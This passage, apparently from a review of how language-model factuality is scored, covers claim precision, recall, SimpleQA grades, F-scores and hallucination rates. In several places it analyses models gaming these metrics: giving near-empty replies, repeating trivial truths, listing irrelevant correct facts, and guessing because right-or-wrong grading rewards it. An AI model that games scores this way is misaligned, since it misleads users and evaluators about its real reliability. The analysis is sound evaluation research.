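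The objection is much stronger for paragraphs, where there is no gold list and a claim fails if the search finds no support. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided, so the share of true claims could be anywhere from 55% to about 97%. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the undecided claims as unsupported. One undecided claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which no search result addressed.

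*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more accurate. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any of this training, a precision of 35.1% on biographies. If the same error rates applied to every claim, its true precision would be about 57%.

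The choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of those models changed. None of the training methods made as large a difference.

Claim precision from an automatic checker is therefore best read as a lower limit, and small differences between models mean little. A defender of the view can still point out that readers would also struggle to check a claim that ten search results do not settle. That justifies withholding credit from the claim, but not calling it false. Reporting undecided claims separately from contradicted ones would preserve this distinction.

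### How to get high precision

Even with better evidence, precision would still favour replies that say little, such as "Luxembourg" in the Benelux example. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of FActScore, citing an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend reporting, alongside the score, how often a model declines to answer and how many facts it gives.

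Models learn to give shorter replies when developers train them on precision, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than 50 without an error. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported, and its replies became much shorter and less detailed.

Adding a reward for the number of correct facts created another problem. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore added a third reward for replies that a judge model preferred to those of the original model. They report that the share of unsupported claims then fell by an average of 23.1 points across six sets of questions, while the number of correct facts rose by 23%. When Amatya and colleagues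 repeated the training, precision on biographies rose by only about one point and the number of supported facts fell. However, they ran a tenth of the original training steps, so their result does not refute the published one.

One of the five methods in the same comparison, FAITH, produced an extremely precision-heavy model. FAITH trains on short gold answers, and the resulting model often answered a request for a biography in a few words.

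| Biographies | Claims per reply | Supported claims per reply | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 |
| The same model after FAITH training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 |

FAITH had the highest precision of all the versions tested, but it produced less than one supported claim per biography. On a more general set of requests, its precision was 10.1% when evaluators counted replies with no claims as zero and 78.1% when they left those replies out.

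Obvious statements can raise a precision score just as short replies can. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could score more than 80% on measures like FActScore by repeating trivial truths about a person in different words. Saying ten times that Joe Biden is a human would earn a perfect score. The paper's remedy is to remove claims that follow from one another and give little weight to those that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists.

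True but irrelevant claims are common even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Amatya and colleagues found them in 36% to 46% of biographies from every version that wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. The real effect is probably smaller, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

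### Measuring what is missing

The natural answer to this objection is to keep counting wrong items and also measure recall. The gold list makes that simple for a list question, but for a biography the evaluator first has to decide what a good reply should contain.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build that list from documents. They retrieve pages about the question and use a language model to extract short factual statements from them. After merging duplicates, they have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the subject). They convert each rating to a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then use a weighted sum of the two as the fact's importance.

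Ordinary recall counts every fact on the list equally. Importance-weighted recall is:

- the total importance of the facts covered ÷ the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for Mary I has three facts, each with two equally weighted ratings. The fact that she was Queen of England gets 5 and 5, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. How she returned to the succession gets 4 and 4, for an importance of 1.5, and a minor detail about her household gets 2 and 2, for 0.5. A reply with the first two facts and a reply with the first and third both have an ordinary recall of 2/3, but the weighted recall is 3.5/4, or 88%, for the first reply and 2.5/4, or 63%, for the second.

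Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and on two broader sets of requests. The results below treat all facts as equally important.

| Requests | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Models with recall above precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6.3 to 14.1 | 3.0 to 10.9 | 0 of 6 |
| LongForm (requests based on web pages and articles) | 20.1 to 33.4 | 4.4 to 8.5 | 0 of 6 |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 28.6 to 38.6 | 30.3 to 44.4 | 3 of 6 |

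They conclude that current models are much better at precision than at recall. That holds for the first two rows but not for LongFact, where half the models did better at recall than at precision. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The LongFact results show why recall cannot replace precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the reference list, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4o mini. Its recall was less than two points higher, at 44.4% against 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower.

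When the researchers shortened the reference lists to the one or five most important facts, models covered those facts more reliably than the full list. A low recall score on the full list may therefore exaggerate what a reader misses, since many of the missing facts are minor.

The absolute figures need as much caution as VeriScore's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 8.0% on biographies here and 35.1% in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, who used a different set of people and searched the web instead of retrieving from Wikipedia. The reference lists are also short, averaging between 7 and 12 facts, and a fact the retrieved pages do not mention can never count as missing from the reply. Incomplete references make precision too low and can make recall too high or too low, depending on which facts the pages leave out.

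*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that existing test sets do not include replies with a known degree of completeness. Researchers therefore have a harder time checking whether a recall measure works than comparing models on recall.

Scores should weight wrong items by importance, as well as missing ones. FActScore counts a wrong date of death and a wrong minor film role in a biography as one error each, although the wrong date is usually worse for the reader. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 6,733 questions, in which small changes to replies omitted or falsified the key information. Existing measures were insensitive to these changes because one altered claim among many barely changes an average. Measures that weighted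 claims by relevance and importance detected the changes more reliably.

A reply can also contain a wrong item without asserting it. If a model is asked how a tossed coin landed and replies "heads and tails", its precision over items is 1/2. Jiang and colleagues argue that this reply should get 0, because naming every possible outcome shows no knowledge. But "heads, or possibly tails" names the same two outcomes and presents them as uncertain. Counting items gives both replies the same score.

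## The case for scoring hedged and declined answers separately

Containment scoring marks a reply as correct if it includes the reference answer. When the question is how a coin landed, it therefore accepts both "heads and tails" and "heads, or possibly tails", whichever side came up. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a confident wrong answer.

Many evaluators object to giving declined answers the same zero as wrong ones because they think a wrong answer is worse than none. A reader who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a plausible wrong name gives them no reason to. On this view, grading needs at least three categories: right, wrong and declined. The evaluator also has to decide how to grade hedged answers.

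### SimpleQA's three grades

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA's three grades on this idea. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the gold answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect, because a reply fails if it contradicts the gold answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged".

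The rule penalises a wrong name, and expressing doubt does not change the grade. The grading prompt, which tells the judge model how to mark, allows hedging and guessing as long as the reply contains the whole gold answer and nothing false. A reply of "Wout Weghorst, but I'd have to check" should therefore pass. The table shows how the prompt grades replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The last column gives the grades under the revised prompt that Haas and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA Verified.

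| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, with a warning that the model is not sure | Correct | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but the model is not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right, with no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted |

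The third and fourth replies contain the same correct name, so they have the same precision and recall over items. Their grades differ because readers can tell only from the fourth reply that something is missing.

Haas and colleagues changed how the judge grades replies that name several candidates. Under their prompt, a model may mention several if it settles on one, and the judge marks that one. If the model never settles, the reply counts as not attempted, so a model gets no credit for listing guesses. "Sweden, Norway or Denmark" would be not attempted, while "Sweden, or possibly Norway or Denmark" might pass if the judge reads it as a choice of Sweden. Both would fail under the original prompt.

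Neither prompt gives credit for narrowing the answer down. Telling a reader that the answer is one of two names is more informative than "I don't know", but the revised prompt grades both replies as "not attempted". The grades also don't measure how well a model places its warnings. A warning doesn't change the grade of a right or wrong answer, although a warning on a wrong answer might save the reader from a mistake.

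### What the F-score rewards

Precision over attempts is easy to raise, because a model could answer only the question it is surest of and score 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore combine it with the share of all questions that the model gets right. If c is the share correct and a is the share attempted, correct given attempted is c/a. The F-score is the harmonic mean of c and c/a:

- F = 2 × c × (c/a) ÷ (c + c/a) = 2c/(1 + a)

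GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and attempted 99.0%, so its F is 0.764/1.990, or 0.384. This F is calculated over questions, unlike F1 over words or items.

Suppose one model attempts every question and gets 50% right, while another attempts 60% of the questions and gets 40% of the full set right. Both have an F-score of 0.50 (1.0/2.0 for the first and 0.8/1.6 for the second), but the first answers 50% of all questions wrongly and the second only 20%.

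Real models have tied in the same way. Haas and colleagues reported an F-score of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude attempted about a third of the questions, and Gemini attempted nearly all of them. Claude answered 16% of the full set wrongly, compared with 69% for Gemini. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini gave 86 more right answers than Claude and 528 more wrong ones, and these differences offset each other in the F-score.

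The formula also shows when a guess raises the expected score. Suppose a test has N questions, and a model has attempted A of them and got C right, so that F = 2C/(N + A). One more attempt adds 1 to A, and adds 1 to C with probability q, so the expected score becomes 2(C + q)/(N + A + 1). This is higher than F if q is greater than C/(N + A), which is F/2.

A model therefore raises its F on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeds half its current F. For the model that attempted 60 of 100 questions and got 40 right, that threshold is 25%. If it guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, it ends up with 50 right and 50 wrong, the same as the first model, and its F stays at 0.50. If it gets 12 right, its F rises to 0.52, even though it has added 28 wrong answers.

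Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem but understate it. They show that a model always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. This is true because the threshold is F/2 and F cannot exceed 1, but most models gain from guesses they are much less sure of. The threshold is 19% for GPT-4o and about 4% for GPT-4o mini, which has an F of 0.086.

The weaker the model, the less a wrong answer lowers its F. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, got 8.6% and 8.1% of SimpleQA right. GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and o1-mini 63.4%, because o1-mini declined far more often. o1-mini therefore gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, yet its F was only 0.8 points higher, at 9.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that the reasoning models may use their extra thinking to recognise when they do not know an answer.

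Evaluators can avoid this by setting the penalty for a wrong answer directly. Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q − p(1 − q) on average, so guessing beats declining only if q is greater than p/(1 + p). This threshold is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. Unlike the threshold under F, it does not depend on how well the model does on other questions.

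The next table applies both penalties to the two pairs of models with tied F-scores.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | F | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that attempts everything | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | −400 |
| Invented model that attempts 60% | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 20 | −140 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 0.28 | 2.9 | −128 |
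| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 0.28 | −41.3 | −594 |

Either penalty separates the models that tie on F. At a penalty of 9, however, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all four. It would also have beaten every model that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, because none of them was right on 90% of its attempts. Wei and colleagues also concede that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the use. A wrong dose in a prescription, for example, does more harm than a wrong date in a quiz.

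Developers still use the F-score. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses it for SimpleQA Verified and describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal". The score also depends on the grading prompt. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong, and gives lists of guesses for the other 20. Its F-score is 0.40 if the judge marks the lists incorrect, as the original prompt requires, and 0.44 if the judge marks them not attempted.

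### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

A model gets a higher F-score by declining a hopeless question than by answering it wrongly, but most benchmarks score the two the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep making confident false statements.

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining always scores 0, but a guess scores more than 0 on average if it has any chance of being right. The best strategy is therefore always to guess, however unsure the test-taker is. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that admits uncertainty and never makes things up with an otherwise similar one that always guesses when unsure. The guessing model scores higher, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

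Kalai and colleagues attribute only some false statements to grading. They show that errors should arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, even if the text contains no mistakes. This is because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but they think grading discourages this.

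"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but the paper suggests that even there an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with some false content.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes putting a confidence target in each question. The instructions state that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and that "I don't know" scores 0. This is the penalty rule above, solved for the penalty. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Some exams, including India's JEE, already penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

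Stating the target matters because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess what the evaluator wants. The heavier the penalty, the more cautious the best-scoring model will be. If the instructions give the target, a single model can adjust and do well at every setting. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing how often the model is right and wrong.

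Kalai and colleagues also want these targets in the main benchmarks, since a developer can ignore a separate test of false statements and still top the leaderboards. One of their examples is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, takes a conflicting view. It argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. That seems right where the user can run the code and see whether it works, but less convincing where the faults would be hard to find.

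The claim that benchmarks shape training is also partly conjecture. The survey of ten benchmarks shows how evaluators grade, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond. If right-or-wrong grading alone determined how models behave, all leading models would guess nearly all the time. But when Epoch AI gave models only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of SimpleQA Verified. The incentive to guess could still exist, but developers can evidently train models to decline despite it, which limits how much grading can explain.

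A penalty also helps only if a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Wei and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA. When they asked models to state their confidence in each answer, the models consistently overstated it. When they asked each question 100 times, more frequent answers were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. So the better of these 2024 models had usable information about their own reliability. Instructing a model to decline when it doesn't know may not be enough to make it use that information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

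Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, with only three grades, a slightly wrong answer and an absurd one get the same grade. They also note that models can show doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question, which a test that recognises only "I don't know" would miss. They defend the confidence target as practical, not ideal, since an evaluator cannot work out how much a mistake would harm each user.

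### Telling every model to guess

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach to declined answers. It tells models to guess and reports plain accuracy. It begins its instruction with "This is a guessing game, not a test," then tells models that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asks for a single best guess.

Epoch's two reasons are that plain accuracy is easier to interpret than an F-score and that models had differed widely in how often they declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 18% whatever it knew. To find a better wording, Epoch compared nine candidate instructions, and the question with no instruction, across 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch withdrew the old scores.

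Epoch's page describes admitting ignorance as more desirable than answering wrongly. But Epoch wants to measure knowledge, and a declined question doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. Once every model attempts every question, a equals 1 and the F-score becomes 2c/2, which is the same as accuracy.

Instructing models to guess when they don't have an answer is a sound way to compare their stored knowledge, but it shows little about how they will respond to ordinary questions. A model that would normally decline to answer can get the same score as one that would normally make something up, because both are instructed to guess. To learn which model to trust, a user needs results from a test that lets models choose whether to answer.

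### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis runs such a test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions ask for just the answer and tell the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. They do not state how much worse a wrong answer is, so the model has no confidence target of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose.

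A judge model gives each reply one of four grades, including "partially correct" for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" for the energy content of a fuel when the gold answer is 24.8. A reply that hedges between candidate answers can be graded "not attempted", as in SimpleQA Verified. In the grading prompt's example, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it is not aware of the answer, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply is graded "not attempted" even though Ginet is the correct answer.

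Two of the test's scores use these grades:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The index, which the firm now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. A model that attempted every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

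The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The name makes it easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are false. A model that attempts every question and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, whether it gets 10% or 90% of the questions right.

Gemini 3 Pro shows how far the two scores can diverge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it led the index in late 2025 with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, mainly because of its high accuracy. Yet its hallucination rate was 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. When it did not answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

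A very low rate can also come from a model that is honest but not much help. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small cannot store many of the facts in these questions. Its 1% rate means that it declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right.

### The figures from autumn 2026

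Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. It put the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in a late-October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Both models ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Models have improved on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

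The October post gives a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, while the December leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives 4% at medium effort. Both can be right because the effort levels differ. The lowest rates on the leaderboard are 4% for Carbon at medium effort, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 8% for a small model called LFM3-1.7B. If the leaderboard also includes Carbon at high effort, that rate must be at least 8%, which is consistent with 11%.

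The firm also changed the test in October. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models therefore score lower on it, but the firm warns that this does not mean they got worse. The hallucination rate should change less than accuracy, because the rate's denominator never included questions that a model answered correctly. Still, anyone quoting a rate should include the date, version and effort setting.

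They should also say whose measure it is. OpenAI published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that archived copies of the launch post first gave 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. OpenAI told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model days later. A gap that large almost certainly comes from a different definition or set of questions.

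### Equal rates, different numbers of wrong answers

Even on the same test, the model with the higher hallucination rate does not necessarily make more errors. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. At a hallucination rate of 50%, a model with 80% accuracy gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, and a model with 40% accuracy gives 30. The last column of the table below gives this share for real models.

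| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 at high effort, 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | about 53% | 88% | about 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, although their rates are 24 points apart. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the December board, has a published accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. Its rate is therefore about 57%, because it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Fable's rate is roughly twice Claude Haiku 4.5's, but it gave about half as many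 wrong answers, on a harder version of the test.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable had declined the remaining 9 questions per 100, and a new version answered all 9 correctly. The new version would still give 12 wrong answers, but these would be the only questions it didn't answer correctly, so the rate would rise from 57% to 100%. Its net score would rise from 67 to 76.

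This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The nine extra correct answers would add 0.9 points through accuracy and subtract about 2.1 through the hallucination rate, so the model would lose more than a point overall despite answering more questions correctly. The example is extreme, since few models would answer every declined question correctly. The net score from the same test would avoid the problem, because a correct answer always raises it and a wrong one always lowers it.

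## The case for one combined score, and what F1 leaves out

Precision and recall often rank two models differently, but someone choosing a model needs a single ranking. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, provides one. It also gives low scores to models that list everything and to models that say almost nothing.

Suppose someone asks a model which US states border Maine. Only New Hampshire does, so a reply that lists all 50 states has a recall of 1/1 and a precision over items of 1/50. If someone instead asks for all 50 states and the model replies "Ohio", precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/50. The ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.51 for both replies, which is higher than for a reply that scores 0.5 on both measures. F1 is only 0.04 for each, because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two numbers.

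F1 also limits the gain from adding guesses. In the earlier example, adding a second and then a third name to every reply raised a model's containment score from 40% to 60% and then 70%. If one name in a reply is correct, F1 over items is 2/3 for a reply with two names and 1/2 for a reply with three. The model therefore averages 0.40 with one name, 0.40 with two and 0.35 with three.

This protection is only partial, because adding a second guess can raise the expected score. Suppose a question has one correct name, and the model's first guess is right with probability p and its second with probability q. Giving both names has an expected F1 of 2(p + q)/3, which is higher than the p expected from giving only the first whenever q is more than half of p. If the two names are equally likely and one of them is right, the expected F1 is 0.50 for giving one name and 0.67 for giving both.

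### What the formula counts

F1 is easier to interpret when written in counts. If a reply has r right items and w wrong ones, and leaves out m items from the gold answer, then:

- Precision = r / (r + w)
- Recall = r / (r + m)
- F1 = 2r / (2r + w + m)

A wrong item and a missing item therefore lower F1 by the same amount. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) note in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that some researchers question whether measures as different as precision and recall should be averaged.

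Llama 2 70B Chat had an F1 of 0.20 in the closed-book test by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Swapping its precision and recall would leave that score unchanged, so F1 hides which of the two was lower. The table shows how different the two cases would be for every 100 items in the gold answers.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40 | about 270 | 60 |
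| Invented model with the figures swapped | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 13 | about 20 | 87 |

The chat model gives three times as many right items as the other model and more than 13 times as many wrong ones, so users would easily tell the two apart.

F1 also gives a score of 0 to every reply with no correct names, whether it lists one wrong name, lists ten, or declines to answer.

### Choosing beta

F1 comes from research on document search. In his textbook *Information retrieval* (1979), van Rijsbergen argued that there is no absolute sense in which one pair of precision and recall values is better than another. The ordering has to come from the user. He therefore included a number, beta (β), for how much weight the user gives to recall relative to precision. In today's notation:

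- F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)
- In counts, F-beta = (1 + β²)r / ((1 + β²)r + w + β²m)

F1 is the case where β is 1. As β approaches 0 the score approaches precision, and as β grows it approaches recall.

People often describe F2 as treating recall as twice as important, but the formula squares β, so one missing item costs as much as four wrong ones. The "twice" refers to something else. Under F2, a small gain in recall is worth more than an equal gain in precision until recall is twice precision. (The textbook prints this ratio upside down.)

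The table applies three values of β to the two models above and to the replies about the Benelux countries.

| Model or reply | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Invented model with the figures swapped | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Germany | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
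| Luxembourg | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The ranking of the Benelux replies reverses when β² is 1/3. Anyone who prefers "Luxembourg" in effect treats leaving out a country as less than a third as serious as adding a wrong one. That might suit the publisher of a school atlas, while an editor who will check every name anyway might choose F2.

β describes what the user wants, so no experiment on the models can settle which value of β is right. Choosing F1 is also a judgement, because it treats the two errors as equally bad, though few papers that report F1 defend that choice. Christen, Hand and Kirielle point out in *A review of the F-measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, and they conclude that the measure should match the objective. An evaluator who doesn't know the readers' objectives can publish precision and recall so that readers can apply their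 own β.

### When opposite errors cancel out

Publishing precision and recall is still not enough if a model behaves in opposite ways on different kinds of question. For example, suppose two hypothetical models take a test with 100 single-answer questions and 100 list questions that each have five correct entries.

Model A names two candidates for every single-answer question, and one of the two is correct on 80 of those questions. On list questions it stops early, giving an average of 2.5 names, two of them correct. Model B attempts only 50 of the single-answer questions and gets 40 right. On list questions it gives ten names, four of them correct.

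| Scores | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| List questions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the two types | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| All items pooled | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The mean of the two types makes the models look identical and perfectly balanced, although neither is balanced on any kind of question.

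Pooling all the items before calculating the scores shows how the models differ in precision and recall, but lists supply 500 of the 600 gold items and so dominate the totals. Model A therefore appears stronger on precision in general, although three out of five of the names it gives on single-answer questions are wrong.

F1 stays at 0.53 throughout. Pooled F1 is always a weighted average of the F1s for the separate types, so when those are equal, changing the weights can't reveal a difference between the types. Only the rows for each type can do that, which is why measured differences between kinds of question matter later.

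The weights matter when the question types have different scores. Suppose a test has 90 single-answer questions with a mean F1 of 0.80 and 10 list questions with a mean of 0.20. Averaging by question gives 0.74, and averaging by type gives 0.50. The first suits someone whose own questions resemble the test's mix, and the second suits someone who cares equally about both types. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) warns that, similarly, a document-labelling model can do very poorly on rare labels and still have a reasonably good pooled F1.

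### Which average comes first

Averaging the F1 scores of the types, as in the table, gives 0.53. An evaluator could instead average precision and recall across types first, getting 0.60 for each, and then compute F1 from those averages, which is also 0.60. Both methods are called "macro F1".

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares two ways to score classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. One averages the F1 scores of all classes, while the other averages precision and recall across classes first and then computes F1. Averaging first never gives the lower score, and the gap can reach 0.5. The gap is largest when precision is near 1 and recall near 0 on half the classes, with the reverse on the other half. Each class then has an F1 close to 0, while average precision and average recall are both about 0.5. Averaging first therefore favours the kind of lopsided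 behaviour that models A and B show.

The order of averaging and computing F1 can also change which system scores higher. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises its score from 0.50 to 0.55 if the evaluator averages first, but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 if the evaluator computes F1 first. They recommend computing F1 first, or at least stating which formula was used.

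*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports an informal survey of dozens of articles that split their data into several test rounds. The articles calculated the F-measure in different ways, and most did not specify which.

In their results for long answers, Jafari and colleagues report a precision of 35.9% and a recall of 30.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongFact, but an F1 of 28.2%, lower than either. A harmonic mean of two numbers can't be lower than both, so the F1 column must be an average of the F1 scores for individual replies. Calculating F1 from the other two columns gives 32.9%.

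Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers F1 unsuitable for averaging. Precision is a share of the items a system gave and recall is a share of the items it should have given, but F1 is a share of a total in between that depends on both. When we average it, he writes, "we don't know what we are talking about". This problem applies directly here. His other main complaint, that F1 ignores the items a system correctly leaves out, has less force, since nobody can count all the wrong names that a model didn't mention. Van Rijsbergen advised showing the distribution of scores alongside any average, which would expose a model that alternates between very good and very bad replies.

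### F1@K and the length of an answer

All of these calculations need a gold list, which a biography or an essay doesn't have. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SimpleQA) proposed a way around this in the paper that introduced LongFact and SAFE. LongFact is a set of 2,280 requests, written by GPT-4, for long answers about objects and concepts in 38 topics. SAFE checks the answers by splitting each one into claims, rewriting vague claims to make sense alone, dropping those it classifies as irrelevant, and looking up the rest with Google.

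As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, Wei and colleagues thought it impossible in most cases to list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain. They instead had the evaluator choose a number K, the number of supported facts beyond which the user no longer cares about getting more. If a reply makes N claims and S of them are supported:

- Precision = S / N
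- Recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
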